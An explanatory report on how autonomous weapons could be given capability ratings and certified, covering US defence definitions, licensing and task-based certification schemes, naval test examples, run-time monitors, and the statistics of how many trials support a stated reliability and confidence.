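# Certifying what an autonomous weapon can do: capability ratings and the evidence behind them

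## Capability ratings, certification and testing: the basic ideas

An autonomous weapon is a weapon system that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It may be able to run several programmes, which are bounded tasks or missions that a commander can order, such as searching a marked area or attacking one class of target. Its performance can differ between programmes, so that it searches dependably but attacks badly. A capability rating is a certified statement of how well the system performs one programme, the conditions in which that holds, and the certifier's confidence in it. The rating is a proposal, but its parts have close precedents in driver licensing, pilot qualification and military weapons testing.

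### What counts as an autonomous weapon

There is no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. According to *Exploring the 2023 US Directive on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, the international debate has mostly used the definition that the US Department of Defense wrote in 2012. The department reissued its policy in January 2023 as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. Its definition covers any weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) compared the two versions and found that the newer one drops "human" before "operator" but defines an operator as a person, so the change is smaller than it looks.

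The definition also covers weapons that an operator watches and can override, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), because it depends on whether the weapon can act without further input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the targets or target groups that an operator has selected. For example, a missile that homes in on the one ship its operator chose is semi-autonomous, however advanced its guidance. The directive excludes mines, although they also go off without a further command.

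In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive, a deadline that NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts in early September. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met it, and any newer version may define the term differently.

Autonomous weapons have been in use for decades. The US Navy has carried the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun, on its ships since 1980. It detects and tracks incoming missiles, and in its automatic mode it fires at them without waiting for a person. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) gives a recent example, the V2U, a loitering munition (a drone that flies over an area until it finds a target) that Russia deployed in February 2025 and that "reportedly" selects and engages targets with no operator. This is hard to confirm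 from the ground, because a drone that chose its own target looks much like one whose operator chose it over a radio link.

The two weapons pose very different problems for a certifier. The Phalanx mostly searches the sea and sky for small, fast objects heading towards its own ship. A munition that searches for targets over land has to tell a military vehicle from a farmer's lorry, in whatever light and weather it meets, while the enemy tries to fool it.

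### Autonomy is not machine learning

People often use "autonomous" and "AI" interchangeably, which causes problems in testing. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), which advises government teams that test such systems during development, carefully distinguishes the two. Autonomy means that someone has delegated a task to a machine. Artificial intelligence is one means of performing the task, and machine learning, in which software learns its behaviour from data rather than from explicit instructions, is one kind of artificial intelligence.

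A weapon can be autonomous without using machine learning. The Phalanx, for example, dates from the 1970s and follows rules that engineers wrote. A program can also use machine learning without having the authority to attack anything, such as one that has learned to mark vehicles in photographs and passes them to an analyst. The guidebook gives the example of a self-driving ground vehicle whose camera software has learned from data, while its route planner might run entirely on hand-written rules.

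Testers therefore have to test an AI component both on its own and inside the complete system. They can measure a vision model on its own by, for instance, the share of vehicles it labels correctly in a set of photographs. They then have to test it again in the complete machine, on a mission, because the camera may vibrate or the aircraft may bank at the wrong moment. The guidebook compares this to an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test first as a subsystem and then in flight with everything else attached. Machine learning adds another difficulty because nobody can tell from inspecting a "black box" component how it will behave in a situation the tests left out.

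### An invented aircraft

One hypothetical example will serve throughout. Imagine an armed, uncrewed aircraft that can run three programmes:

- Programme A: fly a set route and photograph what lies below.
- Programme B: search a marked area and report the vehicles in it.
- Programme C: select and attack a military radar in a marked area.

The aircraft and all its test results are invented. Only programme C makes it an autonomous weapon under the US definition, because it attacks nothing in A and B. Testing the machine once would not be enough, even though the airframe, the engine and perhaps most of the software are the same in all three.

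### Testing it, certifying it, licensing it

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which checks whether it does what its users need. Suppose the specification for programme A requires the aircraft to hold its height to within ten metres in a moderate wind. If the aircraft does so in flight tests, it passes verification. If the photographs from that height are too coarse for anyone to use, it still fails validation, and the fault lies in the specification. This happens easily with autonomous systems. The Department of Defense guidebook lists requirements that are too broad, too narrow, incomplete, inconsistent or untestable among the main difficulties of the field.

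Test and evaluation is the military process of running trials and judging from them what a system can and cannot do. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building and changing the system. Operational testing happens closer to use, in realistic missions and conditions. Any trial needs a test oracle, an independent standard for what the system should have done. To mark the result in programme B, testers must know, independently of the aircraft, how many vehicles were in the area and where they were. An oracle may be as simple as a rule that airspeed must stay within 3% of its target, an example from *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016).

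Tate and colleagues wrote that paper at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit research organisation that studies defence questions for the US government. Under their proposal, evidence-based licensure, a military could permit an autonomous system to carry out particular missions as the evidence for each one comes in. They start from the driver's licence, which helps separate two ideas that people confuse in ordinary speech.

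Certification is a formal finding by an authority that the evidence supports a stated claim. For example, an examiner who passes a learner after a road test has found that the learner drove to the standard. A licence is permission to do something under stated conditions. The licensing office considers the examiner's finding and the applicant's age, training and record before permitting the applicant to drive certain vehicles on public roads. Someone can pass the test and still get no licence, for instance because a court has banned them from driving, but the examiner's finding still stands.

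Permission also has limits. A car licence doesn't let its holder drive a bus or, in an example from Tate and colleagues, run a commercial limousine service. Permission requires enough assurance for the purpose, not proof beyond all doubt, and how much is enough depends on how serious a mistake would be. For the invented aircraft, an authority could certify that programme C performs well in open desert and still refuse to license it for a particular war.

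The analogy with a road test is imperfect, because a vision system that learned from photographs has to be tested on a broader range of cases than a human driver. A road test can last perhaps forty minutes because people resemble one another, so the examiner can assume that a learner who brakes for a child in a blue coat will also brake for a child in a red one. An examiner can't safely assume this about the vision system.

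Certifiers often present the evidence for a capability rating as an assurance case, which consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument connecting the two. For example, forty successful flights over a test range are evidence, but someone still has to argue that they are relevant to a claim about how the aircraft will perform over a valley full of villages.

### The four parts of a rating

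It would be convenient to give the whole aircraft one score. Suppose testers fly 100 trials, with these results.

| Programme | Trials | Passed | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: photograph a route | 70 | 69 | 99% |
| B: search and report | 20 | 17 | 85% |
| C: attack a radar | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| All together | 100 | 91 | 91% |

A brochure could truthfully give the aircraft's overall score as 91%, even though a commander about to order programme C would have closer to a 50% chance of success. The overall score also depends on how many trials of each programme the testers flew. If they had flown ten of A and seventy of C, with the same pass rates, the aircraft would have scored about 62%. And the score counts all failures equally, although a failure in A means a lost photograph and a failure in C may kill people who had nothing to do with the radar.

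So a rating has to name the programme. This requirement is consistent with existing US policy. The Department of Defense's ethical principles for AI, which the directive repeats, require "explicit, well-defined uses" and testing within those uses. Naming the programme includes fixing a pass standard, which takes some thought for C. Tate and colleagues cite a result from computer science that any claim about dependable behaviour can be split into claims about what must eventually happen and claims about what must never happen. Here, the aircraft must attack the radar if it is there and must not attack anything else. An aircraft that never fires would meet the second requirement but be useless, while one that fires at everything would eventually meet the first. A single pass rate may not show which requirement a system fails, so a careful certifier would state a separate rate for each.

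A rating also needs an envelope, meaning the set of operating contexts for which it is valid. An operating context includes terrain, weather, other people and objects, communications, and what the enemy does. Tate and colleagues describe a hypothetical reconnaissance drone that plans its own flight paths. High wind pushes the drone off its path and makes its estimate of its own speed less accurate, which is dangerous near trees, buildings and utility poles. They suggest certifying it first for light wind over flat ground, then for stronger wind or obstructed ground but not both, and only then for general use.

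The "not both" matters because two conditions that are harmless separately may be dangerous in combination, so an envelope can't be a checklist that approves each condition on its own. Testers therefore also care about coverage, which is how much of the envelope's range of conditions their trials have sampled. A hundred flights on calm, clear days at one test range cover very little, whatever the pass rate.

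Two numbers, the reliability and the confidence level, complete the rating. Reliability is the probability that the system completes the programme to the pass standard in a given context. Testers cannot observe it directly, so they estimate it from passes and failures. The confidence level describes how trustworthy the estimation method is. If testers repeated the whole test many times, a method with a 90% confidence level would give a correct bound on reliability at least nine times in ten.

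"90% reliable" therefore describes the aircraft, while "90% confident" describes the testing. Suppose the aircraft flies programme B ten times under constant conditions and passes nine, an observed pass rate of 90%. Using the standard calculation for independent pass-or-fail trials, the testers can claim with 90% confidence that reliability is at least 66%. They can claim that it is at least 90% with only about 26% confidence. After 100 flights with 90 passes, the observed rate is still 90%, but the claim they can make with 90% confidence rises to "at least 85%", because they have more evidence about the same aircraft.

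A certifier can therefore be very sure that a system performs poorly, for example that it works only half the time. That is useful to know before someone orders an attack.

Existing policy is vaguer on this point. The Department of Defense directive requires testing to provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The phrase contains no number. The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A completed rating for the invented aircraft would read something like "programme B, over flat open ground in daylight and light wind with no jamming, reliability at least 85%, confidence level 90%."

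### When nobody is there to adjust

Suppose haze drifts over the route during programme A. In a crewed aircraft, the pilot sees it and drops below it or comes back later, and probably thinks of this as routine. The people who tested the aircraft never had to test the ability to handle haze. They had to show that the aircraft responded correctly to its controls. The pilot supplied the judgement, and was trained and licensed separately.

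Without a pilot, an autonomous system has to notice changes and adjust to them itself. The Department of Defense guidebook treats this as a key challenge of testing such systems. It describes the process using a military term, the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act). With no operator in continuous control, the machine must carry out all four steps in a wide range of conditions. Responsibility for safety then shifts from the user towards the people who design, develop and test the system.

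Testers therefore have to test the adjusting itself, which means changing the conditions during a trial. Flying programme B once on a calm day and once on a windy day isn't enough, because neither flight shows what the aircraft does when the wind picks up midway. For programme C, testers might park a bus next to the dummy radar after the aircraft has chosen its target, to see whether the aircraft detects the bus and breaks off in time.

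Certification often relies partly on a run-time monitor, a separate component that watches the system in operation and triggers a safe response when the system crosses a limit. The monitor also needs testing, both for missed dangers, which would make it less protective than its specification suggests, and for false alarms. If it sends the aircraft home at every gust of wind, the commander has no usable system.

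A system can also respond by handing control back to a person. The guidebook's ground vehicle drives itself on clear roads, but when it detects a construction crew, it pulls over and signals a control room. A remote operator steers it past the crew, and then it resumes driving itself. Testers have to check the stop, the call for help and the return to self-driving, as well as the ordinary driving. Similarly, the Department of Defense directive requires a weapon system to end an engagement or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander intended.

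To comply, the system must first detect that it cannot stay within those limits. It may then also need a working radio link, when an enemy has most reason to jam it. A test of programme C would have to include a case where the bus is beside the radar and the link is down.

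## Existing models for certifying a machine task by task

For a military flight, the US Navy requires engineers to clear the aircraft and a commander to qualify the pilot. *Certifying an Autonomous System to Complete Tasks Currently Reserved for Qualified Pilots* (Costello, 2020), a doctoral dissertation by a serving naval officer, compared the two processes to find a way to certify an aircraft that has no pilot.

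### Clearing the aircraft and trusting the pilot

Before naval personnel can fly a new aircraft, or an old one with new software, an engineering branch of the Naval Air Systems Command must grant a flight clearance. Specialists in flight controls, software, system safety and other fields each review the evidence in their own area. That evidence can range from an expert's opinion to a large body of test data. By granting the clearance, the branch certifies that the aircraft can safely carry out its mission with a qualified pilot. Costello calls pilot qualification "largely a trust process". A helicopter pilot who wants to command an aircraft needs at least 500 flight hours and at least 150 hours in helicopters, and must pass an oral board that typically lasts two hours. A junior officer on the board asks about limits the candidate should know by heart, such as the aircraft's oil pressure.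 The senior officers ask about awkward hypothetical situations. One commanding officer liked to ask about a one-way mission with no guarantee of a safe recovery, a question with no right answer. The commanding officer then decides, without relying on a pass rate, whether to trust the pilot's judgement when things go wrong.

An autonomous aircraft falls between the two processes. The engineers' clearance assumes a pilot, and the commander has nobody to interview.

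So far the Navy has mostly avoided the problem by keeping the machine's behaviour predictable. For example, its carriers can land a jet automatically while the pilot guards the controls. The task is so well defined that certifiers can set a numerical requirement. The main one is 95% confidence that the average touchdown point of the aircraft's hook lies within 15 feet of the target. This is close to a capability rating, since it covers one task in a known setting and specifies a measure and a confidence level. However, a system that landed 60 feet short half the time and 60 feet long the other half would have a perfect average, which is one reason to check other measures as well, as the Navy does.

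The X-47, an uncrewed demonstrator that landed on a carrier in July 2013, was also predictable by design. Engineers wrote its emergency procedures into the software, and a person could override it. If it lost its radio link, it would fly a planned approach to one of three airports or ditch in the sea. Certifiers could check those responses in advance, which they can't do for a machine that has to choose its own responses.

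### Evidence-based licensure

Tate and colleagues would close the gap by licensing the machine much as a state licenses a driver. An authority would license a system for stated missions and environments, under a stated concept of operations. A concept of operations describes how people and the machine work together, including who gives orders and when the machine reports back. For the invented aircraft, a licence for programme B might cover searches over flat, open ground in daylight, with an operator reading the reports as they arrive.

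The licence holder would often be a team of people and machines. An aircraft could therefore get a licence to search under close remote control some time before one to search alone, because dependability is easier to establish in some modes than in others. Success under remote control would also count as evidence for the licence to search alone.

The case for a licence consists of dependability claims, each with its own evidence and argument. A claim states what the system should do or avoid, and in which contexts. Claims can concern safety, security, reliability or performance. Big claims rest on smaller ones. For instance, "The system will not crash into obstacles" might rest on a claim that the system can detect man-made structures in flight. Certifiers can draw on test results, mathematical proofs, earlier certification of related claims and the system's record in similar conditions.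 The developer's track record might also count.

Someone still has to show that the claims about individual tasks together support the claim about the whole system. For example, an aircraft may detect every building in its path but lack the power to climb over the tallest. Tate and colleagues acknowledge that even the safety literature, the most advanced part of the field, had few concrete methods for combining licences for separate modules into a licence for the whole system.

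Their scheme requires six activities during the system's life:

1. Users and developers state explicitly what counts as safe and effective, in terms that testers can check.
2. Developers use formal methods, meaning mathematical proof, to establish what parts of the software can and can't do. They have to plan for this when they choose the system's architecture, because later changes may invalidate the proofs.
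3. Developers write a normative model, a description of good behaviour made up of many test oracles, and testers score the system against it. The model doesn't always have to contain the best answer. Choosing a path through rough ground is hard, but anyone can see that a vehicle stuck in a ditch has done badly.
4. Developers build a virtual test bed, where they run the real software in simulated surroundings and gradually replace simulated components with real ones.
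5. Developers add run-time monitors and test those as well. On the Boeing 787, developers moved a check for misaligned transponder data into the routine that dealt with the fault, but set no standard for the routine and didn't monitor it during testing. They were unaware of how often the fault occurred or how long recovery took.
6. Certifiers periodically re-examine any system that learns, because it may stop behaving as it did in its tests.

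The scheme makes design changes laborious. If the users of programme B decide halfway through development that it should also count people, the engineers have to change the software and then rebuild any part of the case for the licence that the change has undermined.

In return, a military can start using the system as soon as the licensed part is useful, without waiting for a finished machine. Tate and colleagues imagine an aircraft intended for day and night use in all weathers, which is first licensed only for daytime imaging in fair weather and low wind. Data from those early flights then supports a wider licence. Developers can get a licence by improving the system or by finding narrower conditions in which it already works well.

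Their reconnaissance drone follows the same path, starting with light wind over flat terrain and then adding either stronger wind or obstacles. The example ends with a licence for "general operations", which seems too quick. Two kinds of wind and two kinds of terrain make four combinations, and testing all four would justify licensing the drone for strong wind and obstacles together. But adding day or night, dry or wet weather, and jamming or no jamming makes 32 combinations, so a certifier who took the example literally would approve 28 that nobody had tested.

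The framework also dates from 2016, and the paper proposing it judged the methods then available insufficient to support fielding autonomous systems that learn. The framework is a design for a licensing system, and several of the components needed to run it are still missing.

### Task-based certification

The Department of Defense guidebook of 2025 describes a similar approach, task-based certification, as "gaining prominence". The guidebook is advice that programme managers do not have to follow. Testers traditionally mark each requirement on a list as passed or failed. In task-based certification, they ask whether the system can perform a task that the mission needs, in the surroundings where it will have to do so.

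For programme B, testers would break the search into smaller tasks: covering the area, spotting objects, telling vehicles from everything else, and reporting where they are. They would then write realistic scenarios, including threats and unexpected events, and choose measures such as accuracy, time to completion and safety. After each round they could adjust the aircraft and the scenarios. The certification standards could change as the technology and the test methods improved.

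Breaking up the task helps engineers find faults, but it can make the system look better than it is. If the aircraft succeeds at each of the four smaller tasks 95% of the time, and the failures are independent, it will complete the whole search only about 81% of the time. Testers therefore have to run the complete programme as well.

Engineers who see the same scenarios in every round of adjustments will, perhaps without meaning to, build an aircraft that is good at those scenarios, so a certifier would want to hold some scenarios back for the final round. If the standards change, the certificate should state which version applied. Otherwise, a commander may assume that two aircraft with the same certificate met the same test.

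The department compares this to human training, in which people earn certificates one at a time and take on more as they progress. It also suggests using the proficiency standards of human operators as a baseline, which a certifier could use for programme B instead of inventing a pass standard. If trained crews find 90% of the vehicles in an area, the aircraft should do at least as well.

This works only if a suitable human standard exists and makes sense for a machine, and the department accepts that there may not always be one. A crew and an aircraft with equal scores can also make different mistakes. A tired crew might miss one vehicle in ten more or less at random, while the aircraft misses every vehicle under a camouflage net. An enemy who discovered this could hide all its vehicles from the aircraft under nets.

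The guidebook lists several drawbacks. Realistic scenarios and good measures take a long time to develop, and the testing may need simulators, test sites and specialists. The method assumes that the system will keep gaining abilities, but some applications don't need it to. Scoring can also be subjective, particularly when the task involves complex decisions.

Subjectivity matters most for programme C. Suppose the aircraft finds the radar, detects a lorry 200 metres away and abandons the attack. One examiner may call this sensible caution and another a failed mission. Pilot boards have the same problem, but everyone knows that the commander is making a personal judgement. An examiner's opinion is much harder to see once it is part of a pass rate. Writing down the rule about lorries before the trial would help, although no set of rules will cover every case.

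### A helicopter that chooses where to land

Costello tried to have a machine make one such judgement in place of a pilot. He chose the landing of a large helicopter at an unprepared site, such as a field beside a highway or a gap between buildings. Navy pilots must fly 17 training events, totalling 36 hours, to qualify for this. They use a checklist called SWEEP, which covers size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route and power.

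After interviewing senior officers who qualify pilots and following several junior pilots through the process, Costello turned the checklist into eight yes-or-no checks. For a helicopter of the H-60 type, he assumed limits such as these:

| Check | Condition for landing |
|---|---|
| Size | a circle 75 feet across |
| Slope | at most 5 degrees lengthways and 2 degrees sideways |
| Wind | headwind of 2 to 20 knots, crosswind under 5 knots |
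| Power | at least 10% in reserve |
| Elevation | below 3,000 feet |

The remaining checks are that the circle contains no dangerous obstruction, that there is a usable way in, and that there is a usable way out. The helicopter may land only if all eight checks pass. If conditions worsen on the way down, it takes its escape route and starts again.

The machine is free to choose within these limits. For example, on an empty American football field at sea level, with calm winds and no stands nearby, it could land anywhere between the 15-yard lines. Nobody could predict the exact spot, but every permitted spot would satisfy the checks. The certifier therefore only has to approve the limits, not each choice, which makes certifying this kind of behaviour manageable.

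Costello then used a theorem prover, a program that checks logical proofs, to examine the rules. In his model, a landing zone was acceptable only if it met every condition. Four senior naval officers agreed that the rules adequately represented what a qualified commander does on this mission, provided that the underlying assumptions held, including that the sensors would give the machine an adequate picture of its surroundings. Costello says his analysis is a first example of the approach and doesn't formally verify any software.

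The flight data came from the Autonomous Aerial Cargo Utility System, which was experimental and flew with a safety pilot ready to take over. It landed by itself in a field, at a mock forward base, and in a full brownout, when dust blown up by the rotor hides the ground. On one flight, it rejected a site that the safety pilot considered suitable.

More serious problems occurred outside the landing task. During a scripted demonstration in December 2017, the helicopter approached a position that the safety pilot thought might be too close to some trees. On a flight in January 2018, its picture of its surroundings didn't match reality, and it would have flown through trees if the safety pilot hadn't taken control. A proof about landing rules can't rule out this kind of failure, because it holds only if that picture is good enough.

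Costello concluded that the system could complete the landing task under controlled conditions but not in conditions nobody had anticipated, where a pilot would use judgement. The result applies to one system as it was in about 2018, and a better one might cope. It still matters for anyone writing a rating, because the controlled trials alone would have supported a much more favourable rating.

He also looked for a way to measure when a machine's information is too poor to act on. He simulated a radar and an infrared sensor tracking a hostile aircraft, ran 729 combinations of sensor errors, and measured the resulting error in the aircraft's estimated position. From these results he derived equations to predict that error. He then relied on expert opinion to decide how much error was too much. The method therefore still depends on human judgement, but certifiers can see that judgement and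 dispute it.

### Refuelling behind a tanker

In June 2021, specialists from the US armed services, NASA, the civil aviation regulator, industry and universities met online for two days to discuss how the Navy might certify autonomous aircraft. *A Framework for Airworthiness Certification of Autonomous Systems* (Costello and Adams, 2023) records what they agreed. The group worked on one hypothetical task, in which an uncrewed aircraft takes fuel from a tanker through a drogue, a basket at the end of a trailing hose.

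Uncrewed refuelling had already worked in earlier demonstrations, but under interim clearances, which require extra precautions and don't cover general use in the fleet. The summit looked for a route to a permanent one. Its plan gives the unpredictable part of the software as little to do as possible:

1. Conventional software uses satellite positioning to bring the aircraft to a point 5 to 20 feet behind the drogue.
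2. A vision system based on a neural network finds the drogue and supplies its position, and the aircraft steers its fuel probe into it.
3. The aircraft pushes the drogue forward about 10 feet so that fuel can flow, and holds its place by satellite positioning again.
4. When it has its fuel, it backs out and continues its mission.

Throughout, a run-time monitor keeps the aircraft out of a zone around the tanker and inside a "corridor of autonomy" behind it. If the vision system's output would take the aircraft somewhere unsafe, the monitor overrides it. The monitor follows fixed rules about position and doesn't need to recognise a drogue, so engineers can develop and test it with established methods.

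Staying in the corridor protects the tanker but doesn't ensure that the refuelling succeeds. An aircraft could stay in its corridor and never find the drogue. A rating for this task would need one figure for staying in the corridor and another for getting the fuel.

The idea may not carry over well to programme C. A monitor with a satellite position could keep the invented aircraft inside the area its commander marked, but it could not use that position to tell whether the object in the aircraft's sights was a radar or a bus. A second recognition system might be able to, but it would need its own certification, and the same decoy might fool both recognition systems.

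The summit produced an agreed framework, which a military working group on AI and airworthiness endorsed, but no aircraft received a clearance. Costello and Adams recommend human supervision as an additional safeguard. The summit had assumed an unsupervised aircraft, so the recommendation may reflect limited confidence in the technical measures.

### A survey of developers

It is hard to find out how many autonomous systems have been certified. In *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025) asked developers whether their system had gone through a certification process, and whether the certified system included its autonomous component. They also asked how serious a failure would be, and 45% of the 97 respondents chose one of the two worst categories, catastrophic or hazardous.

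The paper appeared in 2025, but its survey data date from April to June 2019, and the researchers note that guidelines for developing and checking autonomous systems came out several years after that. They found respondents through personal contacts, mailing lists, conferences and emails to more than 300 people who had written research papers, so the sample isn't random. Of the 129 people who started the survey, 110 qualified to continue, but some may have qualified because they had used a particular software design method, not because they had built anything autonomous. Respondents could also skip questions.

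The survey is a poor guide to how often developers certify autonomous weapons today. Only 13% of respondents who named their industry worked in the military, compared with 40% in space. Of the autonomous components that respondents described, 12% used machine learning and 35% used explicit rules. Even an accurate count of certified systems would need careful interpretation, because a research prototype may never need a certificate, and an authority can certify a vehicle without certifying its autonomous component.

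### How far the human analogy goes

Each of these models rests partly on an analogy with how people qualify, and the objection to the road-test comparison applies to all of them. An examiner can assume much more about a person than about a machine. The officers on a pilot's board ask about a handful of emergencies and infer how the candidate would handle hundreds of others, because they know how people think. A machine that answers the same questions correctly may not be able to handle any emergency it wasn't asked about.

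The naval commanders Costello interviewed had roughly this worry. They thought engineers could program a helicopter to perform simple tasks, but doubted that it could match a qualified pilot when plans failed. They were also glad that they didn't have to certify such a helicopter themselves. His flight data supports their view, at least for the system he studied.

The contrast is easy to overstate, because the Navy doesn't presume that much about its pilots and also gives them narrow permissions that widen with experience. Pilots face the oral board only after hundreds of hours in the air, and even qualified pilots have limits on what they may do. Except in extreme circumstances, carrier pilots can't use the automatic landing mode until they have completed at least one six-month deployment at sea, because a newcomer might not notice that an approach has become unsafe.

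This suggests a reply to the objection, essentially the one behind the scheme that Tate and colleagues propose. If a certifier can't presume general competence, the licence shouldn't require it. The certifier can restrict the licence to conditions that the tests have covered and demand more evidence than anyone would ask of a person. Machines are easier to test in some ways, because testers can run the software in simulation day and night and record its internal states. A result for one aircraft can also count towards another with the same hardware and software, whereas no two pilots are similar enough for that.

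The reply works well for programme A and less well for programme C. A narrow licence helps only if somebody can tell, before and during a mission, whether the conditions fall inside it. Instruments can measure wind and light, but none can reliably detect that the marked area contains a kind of object new to the vision system. In programme C the enemy also chooses some of the conditions, a problem road authorities don't face when they license drivers. A certifier could exclude decoys from the envelope, but the enemy could then put the aircraft outside its licence by setting up a decoy.

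## How many trials are needed for a stated confidence

Suppose the certifier has fixed the envelope for programme B and the enemy sets up no decoys. The certifier's evidence still depends on how many times the aircraft must fly the programme before an authority can sign a claim such as "reliability at least 90%, confidence level 90%". The calculation is short, but most of the trouble comes from its two assumptions, that every trial has the same chance of success and that the result of one trial has no bearing on the next.

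### Trials without a failure

If the aircraft's reliability is R, its chance of passing n trials in a row is R^n. An aircraft with a reliability of exactly 90% passes ten in a row about 35% of the time, so ten clean flights are weak evidence that it is any better than that. If testers require 22 clean flights, such an aircraft will pass slightly less than 10% of the time, and a worse one even less often, which is what a 90% confidence level means here.

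For any confidence level C, the testers need R^n to be no larger than 1 − C. Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(R), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives the rule:

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

They then round up to a whole number of trials.

| Reliability to show | Clean trials for 90% confidence | Clean trials for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11 | 14 |
| 90% | 22 | 29 |
| 95% | 45 | 59 |
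| 99% | 230 | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,302 | 2,995 |

Testers need about 30% more flights to raise their confidence from 90% to 95%, but ten times as many to demonstrate 99.9% reliability instead of 99%. At 95% confidence, the number of flights needed for high reliabilities is approximately three divided by the failure rate that the testers want to rule out.

Engineers use the same rule for more ordinary products. Schenkelberg (2015), a reliability engineer, discusses a supplier that runs 22 samples through a simulated shipping test without a failure. ReliaSoft, which makes reliability software, applies the underlying mathematics to "one-shot" systems such as a missile, where each launch either succeeds or fails. Programme C is also a one-shot system.

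Accendo Reliability, a training site for engineers, points out that a plan permitting no failures needs the fewest trials. But such a plan also rejects many good aircraft. An aircraft with a true reliability of 95%, well above the claim, completes 22 flights without a failure only about 32% of the time. At 98% reliability, it does so only 64% of the time.

### When a trial fails

Testers can permit a failure if they fly more trials. They then have to add up the probabilities of every result that would count as a pass. With one permitted failure, the aircraft can pass every trial, or fail exactly one, and that one could be any of the n. So the condition becomes:

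R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1) ≤ 1 − C

If the true reliability is 90%, the probability of at most one failure is 10.4% in 37 trials and 9.5% in 38. For 90% confidence, this probability must be no more than 10%, so permitting one failure raises the requirement from 22 trials to 38. Permitting two failures raises it to 52, and permitting three raises it to 65. For 99% reliability at 95% confidence, permitting one failure raises the requirement from 299 trials to 473.

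Testers can also start from the result they got and solve the equation for the reliability at which a result that good or better would have a probability of exactly 1 − C. That reliability is their lower bound. Statisticians call it the exact binomial bound because it uses the probabilities of whole numbers of failures instead of approximating them with a bell curve. This is the "standard calculation" that earlier turned programme B's nine passes in ten flights into a claim of at least 66%.

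The extra flights mostly improve a good aircraft's chance of passing. With 38 trials and one permitted failure, the aircraft with 98% reliability passes 82% of the time, up from 64%, while a bad aircraft's chance of passing stays about the same.

The testers have to choose the number of permitted failures before they start. Suppose they plan 22 flights with none allowed to fail, have one failure, and then decide to fly another 16 and apply the 38-trial rule, which permits one failure. This gives the aircraft two chances to pass. An aircraft with exactly 90% reliability gets through this procedure about 14% of the time, so the real confidence level is about 86%. A programme manager under pressure could extend the test several times in this way, lowering the real confidence further while the certificate still stated 90%.

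### The probability that this aircraft is good enough

A confidence level describes the test method, but a commander would probably prefer to know the probability that this particular aircraft is reliable enough. Bayesian statistics can provide that probability, but this requires a prior, a statement of how probable each possible reliability was before the trials.

The usual starting point is a uniform prior, which makes every reliability between 0 and 100% equally likely. After n clean trials, the probability that reliability exceeds R is 1 − R^(n+1). For 22 successes in 22 trials, this gives a probability of about 91% that reliability exceeds 90%. The classical calculation gave about 90% confidence for the same flights. The uniform prior has the same effect as exactly one extra clean trial. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020)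 reports the same difference in its calculations for driverless cars.

The agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because a uniform prior is itself a definite belief. It implies that before the first flight there was an even chance the aircraft would fail more than half its missions, and only one chance in ten that it was more than 90% reliable. That seems too pessimistic for a machine that has reached its certification flights, and possibly too optimistic for a vision system untested on this kind of ground. Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, puts more weight on reliabilities near 0 and near 100%. With that prior, the same 22 flights give about 97%, six points more than with the uniform prior. The choice of prior hardly matters in a long test with plenty of failures, but certification tests tend to be short, with few failures or none.

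Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced a way to assume less about the prior, now called conservative Bayesian inference, in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The assessor states only the part of the prior that they can defend, for example "I am 50% confident that the aircraft fails at most 2% of the time". Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the most pessimistic conclusion.

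For clean trials, the version that Zhao and colleagues use comes down to one line. Let θ be the assessor's prior confidence that the developers met their goal, ε the failure probability in that goal, and p the failure probability that the certificate will claim as a limit. After n clean trials, the least confidence the assessor can justify is:

θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The formula is pessimistic because of where it places the remaining belief. The calculation treats developers who met their goal as having only just met it, and an aircraft that missed the goal as only just worse than the claim, which is the hardest kind of bad aircraft to catch. For programme B, with a goal of 2% failures and a claim of at most 10%, 90% confidence requires the following number of clean flights.

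| Prior confidence that the goal was met | Clean flights needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 52 |
| 50% | 26 |
| 80% | 10 |

With a prior confidence θ of 90%, the assessor needs no flights, because θ already exceeds the confidence the certificate would state. The method is therefore conservative about everything except θ, and a certifier would have to ask where θ came from. Zhao and colleagues suggest historical evidence, such as the fraction of similar systems, checked in a similar way, that later proved sound. There may be very little such history for autonomous weapons, but the method at least requires someone to write θ down. Testing also can't support a claim of a lower failure rate than the one in the assessor's prior belief. If that belief is only about a 2% failure rate, no number of clean flights will support a claim of 1%.

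This method requires much more testing after a failure. Zhao and colleagues calculated how far a fleet of driverless cars would have to travel, with one fatal accident on the way, to support a limit of about four fatal accidents per billion miles with 95% confidence. The distance was 1.15 billion miles with a uniform prior and 3.88 billion with the conservative method, which started with 90% confidence that the cars met a very ambitious safety goal. On the most pessimistic reading of that starting belief, cars that met the goal would almost never have a fatal accident, so the one accident is strong evidence that they didn't meet it.

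They also warn that the prior that gives the lowest confidence that the failure rate is below a limit isn't the one that gives the highest average failure rate. An assessor who uses the wrong one will always err towards optimism.

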